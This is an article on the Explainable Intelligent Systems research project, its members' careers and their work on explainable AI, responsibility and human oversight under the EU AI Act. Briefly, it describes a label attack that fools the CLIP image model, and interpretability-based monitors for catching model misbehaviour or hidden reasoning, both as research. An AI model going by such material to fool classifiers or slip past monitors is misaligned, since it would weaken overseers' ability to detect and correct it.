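# The researchers of the Explainable Intelligent Systems project and their later careers

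## The project and its researchers, 2014 to 2024

Explainable Intelligent Systems (EIS) was a German research project on whether and how AI systems should be able to explain their decisions. It ran from 2019 to 2024 with money from the Volkswagen Foundation, a private research funder. The project brought together philosophers, computer scientists, psychologists and lawyers from universities in Saarbrücken, Dortmund and later Bayreuth. They all worked on explainable AI (XAI), which is research on methods that make AI systems and their outputs understandable to people.

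Such methods are needed mostly because of machine learning. Traditional programs follow rules written by people, so a patient reader can trace a result back to the rule behind it. A machine-learning system learns statistical patterns from past data, and these are often so intricate that even its developers cannot say why it produced a given result. Ante-hoc approaches build the system from parts simple enough to read, such as a short decision tree. Post-hoc approaches leave the opaque system unchanged and extract information from it afterwards, for instance by varying the inputs and recording how the outputs change. An explanation can be local, covering a single output, or global, covering how the system decides in general.

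The founders of EIS were not sure that explanations of this sort would make AI systems fairer, safer or more trustworthy, though much of the literature took this for granted. In Saarland University's *How does artificial intelligence make decisions?*, the 2020 announcement of the main grant, Kevin Baum, a computer scientist and philosopher, said the group wanted to know to what extent, and why, understanding a system helps society get what it wants from AI, and whether the methods that XAI researchers produce can achieve this. The group expected the answer to vary from case to case, so the project's goal was a "context-sensitive framework" to guide researchers and politicians.

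### From a lecture to a research grant

Researchers in Saarbrücken had worked on the ethics of digital technology since 2014. Holger Hermanns, professor of computer science at Saarland University, came to the subject by accident. He was helping to prepare a large research proposal when it emerged, very late, that a major intended use was the "controlled termination of non-cooperating space objects". This could have meant clearing up space debris or something closer to Star Wars, and Hermanns, alarmed, began asking his colleagues what they thought. He tells the story in *Ethics for Nerds*, a Volkswagen Foundation article about the lecture course that resulted.

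Hermanns developed the course with Baum and the philosopher Sarah Sterz, and it first ran in 2016 as an elective for computer science students. According to *Ethics for Nerds* (Baum and Sterz 2022), it usually starts with moral theories and argumentation theory, moves on to current topics such as surveillance, machine learning and explainability, and ends with a short part on matters like superintelligence. Students write a term paper defending a moral position with a formally stated argument. Baum and Sterz found early on that exercises and real cases often helped these students more than assigned philosophical texts. They teach the subject partly because a developer who never learned to foresee the social consequences of a design may bear less responsibility for them, and they want graduates who can bear it in full. Saarland University reported that in 2019 the course shared first place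 in a public text-message vote for "University Pearl" of the year, a German teaching prize.

Baum says the idea for EIS came out of this lecture, because explainability kept coming up in discussions of quite different demands on AI. By 2018 he, Hermanns and Timo Speith had also presented two papers linking explainability to machine ethics, the study of how to make artificial agents act in morally acceptable ways. In his doctoral thesis, *Building Bridges for Better Machines* (2023), Speith traces his work back to those papers.

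The Volkswagen Foundation funded the project in two stages, first planning and then research. Its project database entry, *Explainable Intelligent Systems (EIS)*, lists a planning grant of 149,900 euros from April to December 2019 and a full grant of 1,859,990 euros from May 2021 to May 2024, which add up to just over two million euros. (For the start of the planning grant, Hermanns's group gives March in Saarland University's *2019-2024*, and the 2020 announcement gives February.) In 2020 the university had put the full grant at around 1.5 million euros. According to TU Dortmund's *New Collaborative Project on AI Decisions*, the project was one of eight alliances that shared about 12 million euros in the same funding round.

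### Ten researchers and their parts

The roles below follow the final team page of Explainable Intelligent Systems, except for that of Cornelius König, whom the page omits.

| Researcher | Discipline | Role in EIS |
|---|---|---|
| Lena Kästner | Philosophy | Project lead and principal investigator |
| Holger Hermanns | Computer science | Principal investigator |
| Eva Schmidt | Philosophy | Principal investigator, Dortmund |
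| Georg Borges | Law | Principal investigator |
| Markus Langer | Psychology | Principal investigator |
| Cornelius König | Psychology | Talks and papers, 2019 to 2020; no formal title on record |
| Kevin Baum | Philosophy and computer science | Associated researcher |
| Timo Speith | Philosophy and computer science | Postdoctoral researcher |
| Andreas Sesing-Wagenpfeil | Law | Postdoctoral researcher |
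| Daniel Oster | Philosophy | Doctoral researcher |

Ulla Wessels, professor of practical philosophy in Saarbrücken, was also a principal investigator. Kästner led the project first from Saarbrücken and then from Bayreuth, where she took up a chair. She works in the philosophy of mind and the philosophy of science and has a background in cognitive science and neuroscience. Her task in the early talks was to work out which kinds of explanation suit which kinds of problem. Schmidt, in Dortmund, works on reasons for belief and action and came to XAI by asking how explanations support trust and responsibility. Borges directs the university's Institute of Legal Informatics. Sesing-Wagenpfeil, who then published as Andreas Sesing, worked there too, and in 2019 he and Baum wrote a paper on the requirements for the explainability of machine-aided decisions.

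Baum had belonged to Hermanns's research group since 2015, according to *Weshalb wir KI verstehen können müssen* (Baum 2019), his slides for a conference of freedom-of-information commissioners. He also did much of the public speaking. Within two weeks in June 2019, he addressed the commissioners, a regional conference on pain and a hospice. He later moved to DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence. Langer, an industrial and organisational psychologist who later held chairs, contributed experiments on how people react to automated decisions.

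König clearly took part in the planning phase, but his formal position, if he had one, is undocumented. The university did not name him among the investigators in 2020, and he is not an author of the large joint paper of 2021. However, the list of talks and publications that Explainable Intelligent Systems kept around the time of the planning grant includes several of his. In September 2019 he, Kästner and Langer presented XAI to work psychologists in Brunswick as a new topic for their field. Days later he, Langer and Nadine Schlicker spoke about psychological experiments on explanation at the project's workshop in Saarbrücken. For the project's conference panel, he wrote a paper with Langer and Tina Feldkamp on how the kind of explanation affects people's reactions to "artificial experts". The list also includes his studies with Langer of automated job interviews.

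### Daniel Oster and the definition of 2019

According to his university page, Oster finished a master's thesis in Saarbrücken in 2019 on "explanation requirements concerning artificial systems", particularly how to transfer transparency from a system's designers to people who did not design it. In his doctoral project, he examined what the philosophy of science and the philosophy of language could contribute to producing adequate explanations of such systems. For the 2019 conference panel, he wrote a paper with Kästner and Sesing-Wagenpfeil on the kind of explanation that artificial experts should provide. In 2020 he and Speith taught two undergraduate courses, one on AI and one on ontological grounding. He also co-wrote a 2021 study with Langer, König and others on how different information about automated interviews affects applicants.

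The gap between designers and everyone else also matters to the definition of explainability that Oster helped to write. Köhl, Baum and colleagues (2019) wrote *Explainability as a Non-Functional Requirement* for software engineers, who use the term "non-functional requirements" for the qualities a system should have, such as security or ease of use, as distinct from what it does. Baum, Langer, Oster and Speith were four of the paper's six authors. The six observed that people who demand explainability often don't make clear what they mean by it, and they wanted a definition exact enough that inspectors could one day certify a system against it.

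*In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) reproduces the resulting definition, which has two steps. First, a piece of information E is an explanation of X with respect to some aspect Y of X, for a target group G in a context C, if processing E in C makes any representative of G understand X with respect to Y. A representative is someone with the background knowledge and mental capacities typical of the group. Second, a system is explainable with respect to Y, for G in C, if and only if there is a means of producing such an E in C.

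It follows that a system can be explainable only to a particular group and with respect to a particular aspect. Bohlender and Köhl, the other two authors, had already drawn this conclusion in *Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems* (2019). For example, the developers of a program that ranks job applicants may be able to understand the weights in its model, while a rejected applicant cannot understand the rejection. Under the definition, information that leaves a typical member of a group puzzled does not count as an explanation for that group, even a poor one.

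Leue and colleagues find the 2019 definition both too strict and too lax. Explaining usually takes several exchanges, so they ask only that a piece of information contribute to understanding. But they also require it to be provably correct, which the 2019 definition does not. How much this omission matters depends on whether a person can understand something through a falsehood. If not, the definition already implied correctness. The new requirement is also hard to meet. An explanation must follow from provably correct models of the system and its surroundings, and Leue and colleagues concede that complete correctness is a problem for models of the surroundings. Post-hoc methods often approximate an opaque system with a simpler one, and many of their results would fail such a test. The support for the change is thin, consisting of a reading of earlier definitions and two invented traffic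 scenarios.

Engineers are also still working out how to put explainability into practice. It can conflict with security, cost and precision, and *Requirements Engineering for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2022) credits Köhl and colleagues with proposing to limit such conflicts by charting explainability in one diagram with the other quality requirements. *From Quality Properties to Practice* (2026) still treats explainability as hard to specify precisely, because a usable requirement must state who needs the explanation, in what context and form, at what level of detail, and how to check it.

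In 2021 Oster, Langer and Speith shared first authorship of the project's large joint paper, and Speith later wrote that discussions with Oster and Langer had helped make his thesis possible. The project's final team page records that Oster has died and is "sorely missed".

### The model of 2021

Eight of the ten researchers co-wrote that joint paper, all except Borges and König. The preprint is dated February 2021, so the group finished it before the full grant formally began. Explainability approaches are methods or procedures that supply information to help someone understand an AI system. *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?* (Langer, Oster and colleagues, 2021) begins with the complaint that researchers kept devising new approaches but seldom checked whether these gave people what they wanted. The paper therefore starts from what people want.

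Stakeholders fall into five classes. Users, such as doctors, judges or hiring managers, work with a system's output. Developers build the system, and deployers decide to bring it into a hospital or company. Affected parties are people whose treatment, loan or job depends on the system. Regulators set the legal and ethical rules for everyone else. One person can belong to several classes. Langer and colleagues adapted the list from a mainly computer-science literature and warn that it may leave some people out.

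The paper uses the term "desiderata" for what stakeholders want from a system. A term search found more than 100 publications that present XAI as indispensable to at least one desideratum, and the group used these to compile a table of 29, from acceptance to verification. Users want usable systems and well-judged trust, developers want to verify that a system works as intended, affected parties want fairness, deployers want acceptance and legal compliance, and regulators want accountability and trustworthiness. (A trustworthy system deserves trust, but people can also trust a bad system.) When a publication did not specify who wanted something, the group assigned the desideratum to a class of stakeholders, and it says it relied mostly on common sense to do so. Not every desideratum has a claim to be satisfied. For example, a candidate may want to know exactly why she scored badly on a selection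 test, but the answer might allow later candidates to game it.

In the model, an explainability approach provides explanatory information that helps a stakeholder understand the system, and this understanding affects how far the stakeholder's desiderata are satisfied. Satisfaction has a substantial facet and an epistemic facet. For fairness, the substantial facet is satisfied if the system is fair enough, and the epistemic facet is satisfied if the stakeholder can tell whether, and to what extent, it is fair. Explanations can help with the epistemic facet of any desideratum, but their effect on the substantial facet varies a great deal. For example, understanding a recommendation better in itself makes someone more autonomous in deciding whether to follow it, whereas learning that a system violates an ethical principle does not make the system more ethical, although the person may then know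 what needs repair.

Context affects the chain at two points. People understand less from the same information when they are under time pressure or have a heavy workload, and a desideratum requires more understanding when money, relationships or rights are at stake. Whether the person liked the outcome also matters. Langer and colleagues cite an experiment by Kizilcec in which explanatory information changed people's sense of fairness only when the result had violated their expectations.

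Hiring, an example the group had used from early on, shows how the parts fit together. In the Brunswick talk, according to Explainable Intelligent Systems (2019), Langer pointed out that a ranking of candidates alone does not equip a personnel manager to choose competently between two of them. If the manager wants the ranking to be fair, the steps that Langer and colleagues describe for fair outputs in general would run roughly as follows.

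The first step is to establish who is involved and what they want. The manager is the user, the applicants are affected parties and the company is the deployer. It also matters whether the manager is a novice with such systems. The next step is to define "fair". It could mean that equally qualified people receive similar ranks, or that men and women reach the shortlist at similar rates, and a system can meet one standard while failing the other. The chosen standard determines what the manager must understand to apply it. Presumably she needs to know whether sex or ethnic origin influenced the ranks, either openly or through another entry in the file. For that, she needs information about how much such features contributed to a result, or how the system treats one group compared with another. The choice of method comes after these steps. Langer and colleagues think post-hoc, local methods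 are the most likely to fit, because these can show the weight of each feature in a single result or let the user compare sets of cases.

The last step is an experiment in which researchers show the explanations to managers and test whether the managers can say why a ranking is fair or unfair and predict which applications would be treated unfairly. If they cannot, an earlier step has a problem, perhaps in how the information is worded or in a method that cannot provide the right kind of information. If they can, and they have learned that the ranking is unfair, the explanation has succeeded. The epistemic facet is satisfied but the substantial one is not, so a developer has to change the system.

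The choice of local methods looks doubtful in this example. Langer and colleagues themselves caution that local explanations give only a limited picture and may not represent how a system decides overall. A manager could read sound explanations of ten rankings and miss a bias that appears only across a thousand, so she would also want global information for any standard that compares groups. The rejected applicant has a different problem because she never uses the system herself. For people in her position, Langer and colleagues allow for a human go-between, who must first understand the system well enough to explain it.

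Understanding a system better does not always make everyone more satisfied with it. In an earlier experiment by Langer and others, participants given more information about an automated selection system found it more transparent but accepted it less. A regulator might welcome that result, but the company that bought the system might not. People who learn where a system tends to fail may also trust it less. Langer and colleagues describe this as a loss on the substantial facet of trust. That description fits poorly with their own table, which gives the desideratum as "calibrate appropriate trust", because by that wording a fall in trust towards an unreliable system is a success.

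The table also shows the paper's most sobering finding, that most of the publications did not test their claims. For nearly every desideratum, the column for publications without any empirical investigation is by far the longest, and many of the 29 desiderata have nothing in the other columns. Where experiments existed, as for trust, their results were partly mixed or inconclusive. The exact proportions deserve little weight because they come from a term search, not a systematic review, but the imbalance is too large to be an accident of the search. In 2021, the usual case for XAI therefore rested largely on repeating untested claims.

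The model is a guide to what one would have to measure, and its illustrations are hypothetical, so it does not fill that gap. Its boldest claim, that explanations satisfy desiderata by way of understanding, is itself open to test. An explanation might raise acceptance merely because it sounds reassuring, and the diagram has no arrow for an effect that doesn't depend on understanding. Starting from a settled list of wishes may also be a practical problem. A separate German research programme found that users' needs for explanation are diverse and "change dynamically", according to Paderborn University's *TRR 318-2*. The model does feed results back into the process, but a manager whose questions change halfway through a shortlist needs something closer to a conversation, and Langer and colleagues noted that fully interactive approaches were still rare.

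The whole chain depends on understanding, which is the concept the paper leaves most open. Langer and colleagues say that understanding comes in kinds and degrees, and they suggest ways to measure it, such as asking people to predict a system's output or to draw how they think it works. They leave what understanding is to the philosophical debate. Speith and others returned to this question in 2024 with a proposal, listed on PhilPeople, to define understanding in XAI through human abilities.

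## Explaining and understanding AI: Kästner, Speith and Schmidt, 2021 to 2026

The 2021 model left open what people have to understand about an AI system, and Kästner, Speith and Schmidt have all kept working on this question. Kästner studies what researchers must find out about a trained system before anyone can predict what it will do. Speith works on how engineers can specify and check for explainability. Schmidt works on what people need to know about a recommendation to be accountable for following it.

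Kästner became a junior professor in Saarbrücken in 2019. In 2022, after a brief appointment in Tilburg, she moved to Bayreuth as professor of philosophy, computer science and artificial intelligence, a post she still holds according to the University of Bayreuth's *Prof. Dr. Lena Kästner*. When she started in the newly created professorship, she told the university that her work begins one step before regulation, because people need to understand AI to know how they want to use it. She later studied regulation itself as a research fellow at the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin. According to the institute's *Prof. Dr. Lena Kästner*, her questions there included how to attribute accountability when someone deploys an AI system, and whether such practices fit what philosophers and lawyers mean by causation.

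Speith earned his doctorate in Saarbrücken and joined Kästner in Bayreuth as a postdoctoral researcher. In April 2025 the University of Bayreuth listed him as a fixed-term lecturer at Kästner's chair (*Dr. Timo Speith*). Schmidt came to Dortmund as an assistant professor in 2019 and became Professor of Theoretical Philosophy on 1 January 2025, according to TU Dortmund (*Eva Schmidt*). She is also a principal investigator for trustworthy AI at the Lamarr Institute, an AI research centre. In July 2026, two years after the funding ended, TU Dortmund still described her as a member of EIS (*Prof. Dr. Eva Schmidt*), and the 2026 paper *What is AI ethics, and what is it good for?* credits the project.

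### From trust to mechanisms

Experiments had not shown that explanations reliably make people trust AI systems. In the workshop paper *On the Relation of Trust and Explainability* (2021), Kästner, Langer, Speith and three colleagues therefore advised requirements engineers to aim for trustworthiness before trust, because misplaced trust is more dangerous than a lack of trust.

Somebody still has to understand the system well enough to judge whether it deserves trust. Laypeople often trust a technology because they believe that someone understands it deeply. In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) argue that the usual XAI methods cannot give even experts such an understanding of complex AI systems.

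Kästner and Crook call the usual approach a divide-and-conquer strategy. Researchers develop many methods, identify the situations in which people need explanations, and match the methods to the situations. One well-known method, LIME, fits a simple model around a single classification to show which features mattered most. Counterfactual explanations tell a person which changes to the input would have led to a different decision. Kästner and Crook count both as successes. LIME has helped people judge which of two classifiers is better, and a rejected applicant can use a counterfactual to decide what to change.

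But neither method shows how the system's internal structure turns inputs into outputs, so neither lets anyone predict what the system will do in a new situation. Adding more methods doesn't solve this, because each captures one kind of information and the results often remain unconnected. Kästner and Crook compare this with an EEG, which measures electrical potentials but cannot reveal the brain's structure. Even the methods that XAI researchers call global have this limitation. A partial dependence plot, for example, shows how a feature affects the outputs across the whole model, but not which parts of the model produce the effect.

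The missing knowledge concerns the system's functional organisation, meaning the parts that produce its behaviour and how they act together. Programmers choose the number of layers and the learning algorithm, but this organisation emerges in training. Kästner and Crook call an explanation "holistic" if it captures the whole organisation.

Kästner and Crook argue that such explanations are needed mainly for safety. A system can receive far more inputs than anyone could test, so good test results cannot rule out a surprising failure. Their example is CLIP, a model that learned to match images with text. If someone sticks a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classifies the apple as a phone. Ordinary reliability tests would not have predicted this, and a method that highlights the label as the decisive feature does not explain why CLIP relied on it. Researchers who studied the inside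 of the model found neurons that respond both to images and to written words, which made the mistake easy to explain and predict. A similar weakness in a system that scans for weapons at an airport would be dangerous. Kästner and Crook also think this kind of knowledge is needed for the human oversight required by Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which includes a duty to understand a system's capacities and limits.

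### How researchers took a curve detector apart

Kästner and Crook propose that researchers study complex AI systems as biologists study organisms, using strategies from the life sciences. This is their version of mechanistic interpretability, which looks for the parts inside a trained model and how they work together. Decomposition breaks a capacity down into simpler functions, localisation assigns each function to a part of the system, and recomposition rebuilds the system from what researchers have learned. The approach is distinctive because researchers coordinate these steps and revise their hypotheses as they go, often using ordinary XAI methods as tools.

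Their main example is a series of studies by Chris Olah and colleagues in the online journal *Distill*. Olah's group examined InceptionV1, a neural network that classifies images. For each neuron in the early layers, the group first generated an image that activated it as strongly as possible. It then sorted the neurons into families, such as those that respond to lines, colour contrasts or curves.

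They then traced the curve neurons' connections back towards the input and found a circuit that no programmer had designed or marked as a separate part. It has about 50,000 parameters spread over five layers. Simple edge filters combine into rough lines, which combine into lines and early curves, which in turn combine into curves.

From the pictures alone, the neurons might have been responding to particular curved objects and not to curves as such. The group checked how the neurons responded to natural images, then tested them on artificial curves with different colours and fillings. The responses stayed the same. Finally, one of the researchers built a curve detector by hand, setting the weights to follow the algorithm the group thought they had found. Given the same images, it behaved very much like the original. Kästner and Crook regard this as a severe test, which a false hypothesis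 would very probably have failed.

The work is impressive, but it explains only how one network detects curves, which falls far short of explaining the network's entire functional organisation. Kästner and Crook themselves present the case as a proof of principle.

### Does safety need the whole picture?

They answer worries about larger systems mostly with reasons for hope. Nobody has to inspect all 175 billion parameters of GPT-3 one by one, because patterns recur and researchers can automate part of the search. Findings about one language model may carry over to others. Unlike neuroscientists, researchers know every connection in the network they study and can run any experiment they like on it. If the work remains slow, requiring it before deployment in high-stakes settings could give democratic politics time to react.

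Philosophers have mostly built on this position. Rabiza (2026), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, recommends the same steps of decomposition, localisation and recomposition and adds examples from language models. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) takes up the idea of a coordinated research strategy. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, are also sympathetic but argue that the field can succeed only if a conjecture they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism is true. Kästner and Crook make a similar assumption. They say they see little reason to think that trained models contain structure too alien for humans to grasp, but if models do contain such structure, better coordination will not help.

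Critics outside philosophy have been harsher. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025) argues that years of effort have failed to provide insight into AI behaviour because the field rests on a flawed assumption. The CLIP result alone makes this verdict too sweeping. Evidence from October 2026 also favours the optimists. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata returned to InceptionV1, which he had helped to study for *Distill*. Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer, and many concluded that networks pack unrelated concepts together. Cammarata now attributes most of the confusion to ordinary flaws in the architecture and to weak tools. Improving the architecture, without changing the model's size or training data, made 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret.

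Interpreting individual neurons is only the first step in explaining a model, however. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), most current methods for finding circuits in language models identify the computation behind a single token, a word or part of a word. Behaviour that develops over a long answer is much harder to analyse. Mechanistic researchers can therefore explain single outputs without knowing how the system works as a whole, which is a version of the problem that Kästner and Crook found in the rest of XAI.

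The interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic had long pursued the aim that Kästner and Crook recommend. In December 2026, team researcher Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had shifted its focus to work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, while the company was already using monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. Google DeepMind's team had turned away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) reported in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

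Anthropic's reasons support part of the 2024 argument. Newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so people who read only the outputs may miss more, and the team also needs to find out why models have misbehaved. Both require looking inside the system. But the decision counts against the claim that safety needs a holistic explanation, since a monitor can catch a problem even if nobody knows how the rest of the model works. Kästner and Crook partly concede this in their reply to the objection from complexity, where they say that rather abstract descriptions may be enough in some cases. This makes their position more plausible but less distinctly holistic. It is uncertain how much partial knowledge can achieve, and Lindsey does not consider the new tools reliable enough to be the main defence.

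### Speith and explainability as a requirement

Mechanistic research is expensive, and most developers will never do it. They need to know how much explainability a particular product requires and how to tell whether it has enough. Speith has worked on these questions with requirements engineers since he helped write the 2019 definition. In 2021 he, Larissa Chazette and Wasja Brunotte revised it. Their version keeps the references to an aspect, an audience and a context but adds an explainer, which supplies the information. The explainer can be a separate program or a person, so an engineer may meet the requirement without building explanations into the system. The three also catalogued how explainability affects other software qualities.

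In *How to Evaluate Explainability?* (2022), Speith proposed three criteria for evaluating the information that a system provides. People must be able to understand it, it must be faithful to how the system works, and it must enable them to assess the system. The first two can easily conflict, because the simplest account of a complicated model is often not the most accurate.

Engineers also worry that explainable systems perform worse. Crook, Maximilian Schlüter and Speith replied in 2023 that this depends on the resources available, the field of application and the risks, so a general rule that greater accuracy reduces explainability, or the reverse, is a poor guide. In the same year, Speith, Kästner and three colleagues distinguished eight sources of opacity, some of them social rather than technical. For example, a method that simplifies a neural network does not help people who cannot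 understand a system because its owner keeps it secret.

In 2024 Speith and others extended the requirement to hardware. Microchips are opaque too, and tampering during production may go undetected. Their proposal for "explainable hardware" applies the steps of the 2021 model to chips. They tested the framework in a small survey of hardware experts. The survey suggests uses for the framework but does not show that it makes chips safer.

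Kästner often co-authors Speith's other recent work. In 2024 they and four colleagues mapped how XAI might contribute to fairness at different stages of an AI system's life, and in 2025 they wrote a paper on research into deepfakes in criminal investigations.

### Answering for a recommendation

Speith's demand for faithful information also matters for Schmidt's best-known contribution to the project, a paper about responsibility. In *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) discuss a personnel manager, Herbert, and a Black applicant, April. April can rightly blame Herbert if he rejects her because of her race and gender, but there may be nobody to blame if a fully automated system ranks her last for the same reason. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap.

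Baum and colleagues give two reasons for closing the gap. First, people who may face blame have an incentive to decide carefully. Second, April, unlike the victim of a natural disaster, seems to be owed someone who admits the wrong and makes amends.

It may be impossible to single out anyone to blame, even among obvious candidates such as the developers or the company that bought the system, because so many people contribute to it. Often none of them could have foreseen the particular result. Even the least biased system that anybody could build might treat a few applicants unfairly. Baum and colleagues conclude that a person should often make the final decision, except where the stakes are low, as with film recommendations, or where time is too short, as in some situations with self-driving cars.

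Putting Herbert in charge is not enough to make him morally responsible, because people are responsible for an action only if they can know what they are doing under the relevant description (the epistemic condition). Someone who turns on a light and, through a freak fault, electrocutes a neighbour knows about the light but not about the electrocution. Likewise, Herbert knows that he is rejecting April, but if a trustworthy body has accredited the system and he has no access to the system's grounds, he cannot know that he is discriminating against her. An explanation that mentions her postcode, her hobbies and her university might make him suspicious.

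Herbert's position is even worse when he and the system disagree. Suppose he had placed April among the top three and the system had not. The system may be biased, or it may have detected that people with her qualifications soon leave for better jobs. Herbert cannot tell which, so it would be arbitrary to follow either the system or his own judgment. Baum and colleagues argue that such disagreements matter even if they are rare, because a system that only confirms what Herbert already thinks is pointless. It can improve his decisions only by disagreeing with him, and that is when he most needs an explanation.

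They think the explanation should give reasons. Philosophers distinguish normative reasons, the facts that count for or against an action, from motivating reasons, the considerations on which someone acts, which may be false. Herbert needs to know the system's motivating reasons and their weight so that he can compare them with the facts. In one version of the story, April's mother bribed Yale to admit her. A counterfactual explanation would show Herbert only that the system would have recommended April if there had been no bribe. A reason explanation would show whether the system had counted the bribe against her or had merely stopped counting the Yale degree in her favour.

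Some philosophers reject the idea that AI creates a responsibility gap. Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* that it leads to an abundance of responsibility instead. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, a 2022 paper, warns that explanations could hide the responsibility of developers. Baum and colleagues can accept part of both points, since they don't deny that developers may share the blame, and they present their proposal as a good way to secure responsibility but not the only one.

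Baum and colleagues insist that the reasons given to Herbert must be the ones that produced the recommendation, and they rule out confabulation. Yet they admit that a neural network may contain no reasoning process, or one too complex for people to grasp. For such cases they suggest building a simpler system that behaves similarly for similar inputs and taking the reasons from that. They point out that the reasons people give for their own actions are approximations too. This is a fair reply where Herbert only wants a second opinion on April's work experience. It is weaker where he needs to detect discrimination, because an approximation that leaves out the influence of her race would reassure him when he should be suspicious. Whether he can then answer for the decision depends on how faithful the explanation is, which the philosophical argument cannot guarantee.

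Schmidt has since defended the idea that AI systems have reasons. In *The Reasons of AI Systems*, a talk in Leipzig, Schmidt, Baum and colleagues (2024) argued that it can be fitting to explain a system's outputs by its own practical reasons and reasoning. They start from the premise that people use AI systems because these work so well for them. This is hard to dispute, but a critic may doubt that explaining why the systems work well requires attributing reasons to them, since a thermostat also works well.

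Schmidt does not treat AI systems as equal to human agents, though. *Let's Talk AI with Eva Schmidt* (2025), an interview by Barbara Steffen that Springer published in 2026, includes the view that current systems plausibly lack humans' two-way powers, which are powers to either act or refrain. A fragile glass has only a one-way power, because it breaks whenever something strikes it hard enough. A hiring system without two-way powers could have reasons for ranking April last and still not be open to blame, so Herbert would have to answer for the decision.

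## Human oversight of AI: Langer, Hermanns and König, 2021 to 2026

After 2021, Markus Langer and Holger Hermanns increasingly worked on when a person can supervise an AI system well, which depends on more than good explanations. Herbert, the personnel manager in the 2022 argument, can be responsible for a hiring decision only if he notices when the system is wrong about an applicant and can do something about it. A good explanation may help him notice, but it cannot give him the authority to overrule the system or keep him attentive through four hundred applications.

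Langer told Barbara Steffen in the interview *Let's Talk AI with Markus Langer* that his interest in AI began with his master's thesis on hiring. According to the University of Freiburg's *Prof. Dr. Markus Langer*, he was a postdoctoral researcher in Saarbrücken until January 2023 and then spent nine months in Marburg as an assistant professor of psychology and digitalisation. He became professor of work and organisational psychology in Göttingen in October 2023 and moved to a chair in the same subject in Freiburg in February 2024. One of his current projects is about AI in the justice system.

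Hermanns stayed in Saarbrücken, where he holds the chair of Dependable Systems and Software. In December 2022 the Saarland Informatics Campus also identified him as spokesperson of the Center for Perspicuous Computing (CPEC), a joint venture of researchers in Saarbrücken and Dresden. CPEC studies how to build systems that people can understand, whether or not they contain AI. Hermanns often cites the diesel emissions scandal, in which carmakers' software worked against the interests of owners and society and was so complex that the misuse stayed hidden. In *Let's Talk AI with Holger Hermanns*, an interview from about 2024, he said the centre had 50 to 60 researchers. He also predicted that AI would get no further than 2 or 3 on a scale from ChatGPT at 1 to superhuman general intelligence at 10, a forecast that now looks too low. CPEC (2022) announced about 13 million euros from the German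 Research Foundation for 2023 to 2026, partly for new work on societal aspects. In November 2026 TU Dresden's *Für verständliche und kontrollierbare Softwaresysteme* (2026) reported a third funding period, again worth about 13 million euros.

Cornelius König has continued to publish with Langer. In 2021 they and a third author studied how automated decision support changes the work of selecting staff, and in 2022 they and others looked for signs of everyday work stress in people's voices. By 2026 they had also published *Explanations as time-efficiency pitfalls in AI-assisted clinical decision-making* with Hunsicker and others. Judging by its title, the paper concerns the time that explanations can add to clinical decisions, which matters to any supervisor with many cases to check.

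### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act made human oversight a legal requirement. Langer told Steffen that he found it impressive how such a clause could steer research and its funding. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, reprint the article in full. It applies to high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring or medicine. Providers must design these so that people can oversee them effectively during use, with the aim of preventing or minimising risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. The oversight measures must be in proportion to the system's risks, autonomy and context, and the people who carry them out must be able, as far as appropriate, to:

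- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar.

For remote biometric identification, two competent people must also separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions in areas such as policing and border control.

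The Act came into force in August 2024, but its provisions take effect in stages, and their timetable and content have been changing. Two years later, makers of medical devices still did not know whether all the requirements would apply to them, according to Hogan Lovells' *The concept of human oversight over AI in medical devices*. After political developments on 7 May 2026, the law firm nevertheless advised them to design for the oversight rules as they stood.

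Hermanns told Steffen that he thinks the human oversight requirement is meant to let responsibility pass to a person. A system that screens university applicants, for example, must not discriminate, which he considers almost impossible to achieve with current technology. If a qualified person oversees the system and can be held responsible, the usual arrangements for insurance and compensation can work again. That would be convenient for the courts, but unfair to the supervisor if she had no real chance of preventing the harm.

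### Four conditions for effective oversight

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) tried to say what a person needs to oversee AI effectively. They take the purpose of oversight to be mainly to mitigate risk, and argue that this requires causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Langer and Kevin Baum were among the seven authors, and Explainable Intelligent Systems funded part of the work.

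Sterz and colleagues give several examples about a university that uses an AI tool to assess applicants. The tool's supervisor has causal power if she can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. It may be enough that she can disregard a recommendation and report the problem to the provider, whereas someone supervising a factory robot might need a stop button. If the admissions committee ignores her objections by default, she has only what they call a pseudo-option.

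An overseer has epistemic access if she knows enough about what the tool is doing, which risks are present, how she can intervene and what would happen if she did. Some of this knowledge is social or cultural. To spot an unfair assessment of a foreign applicant, for instance, she may have to know how schools in the applicant's country award marks.

Self-control means that she can choose any course of action open to her and follow it through. A badly sleep-deprived supervisor lacks it, as does one whose job is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander. Finally, she must want to reduce the risks and give suitable weight to the interests of everyone involved. A racist supervisor who deliberately overruled the tool whenever it ranked people of colour highly would fail this condition, even though he knew what he was doing, had the power to do it and was in full control of himself.

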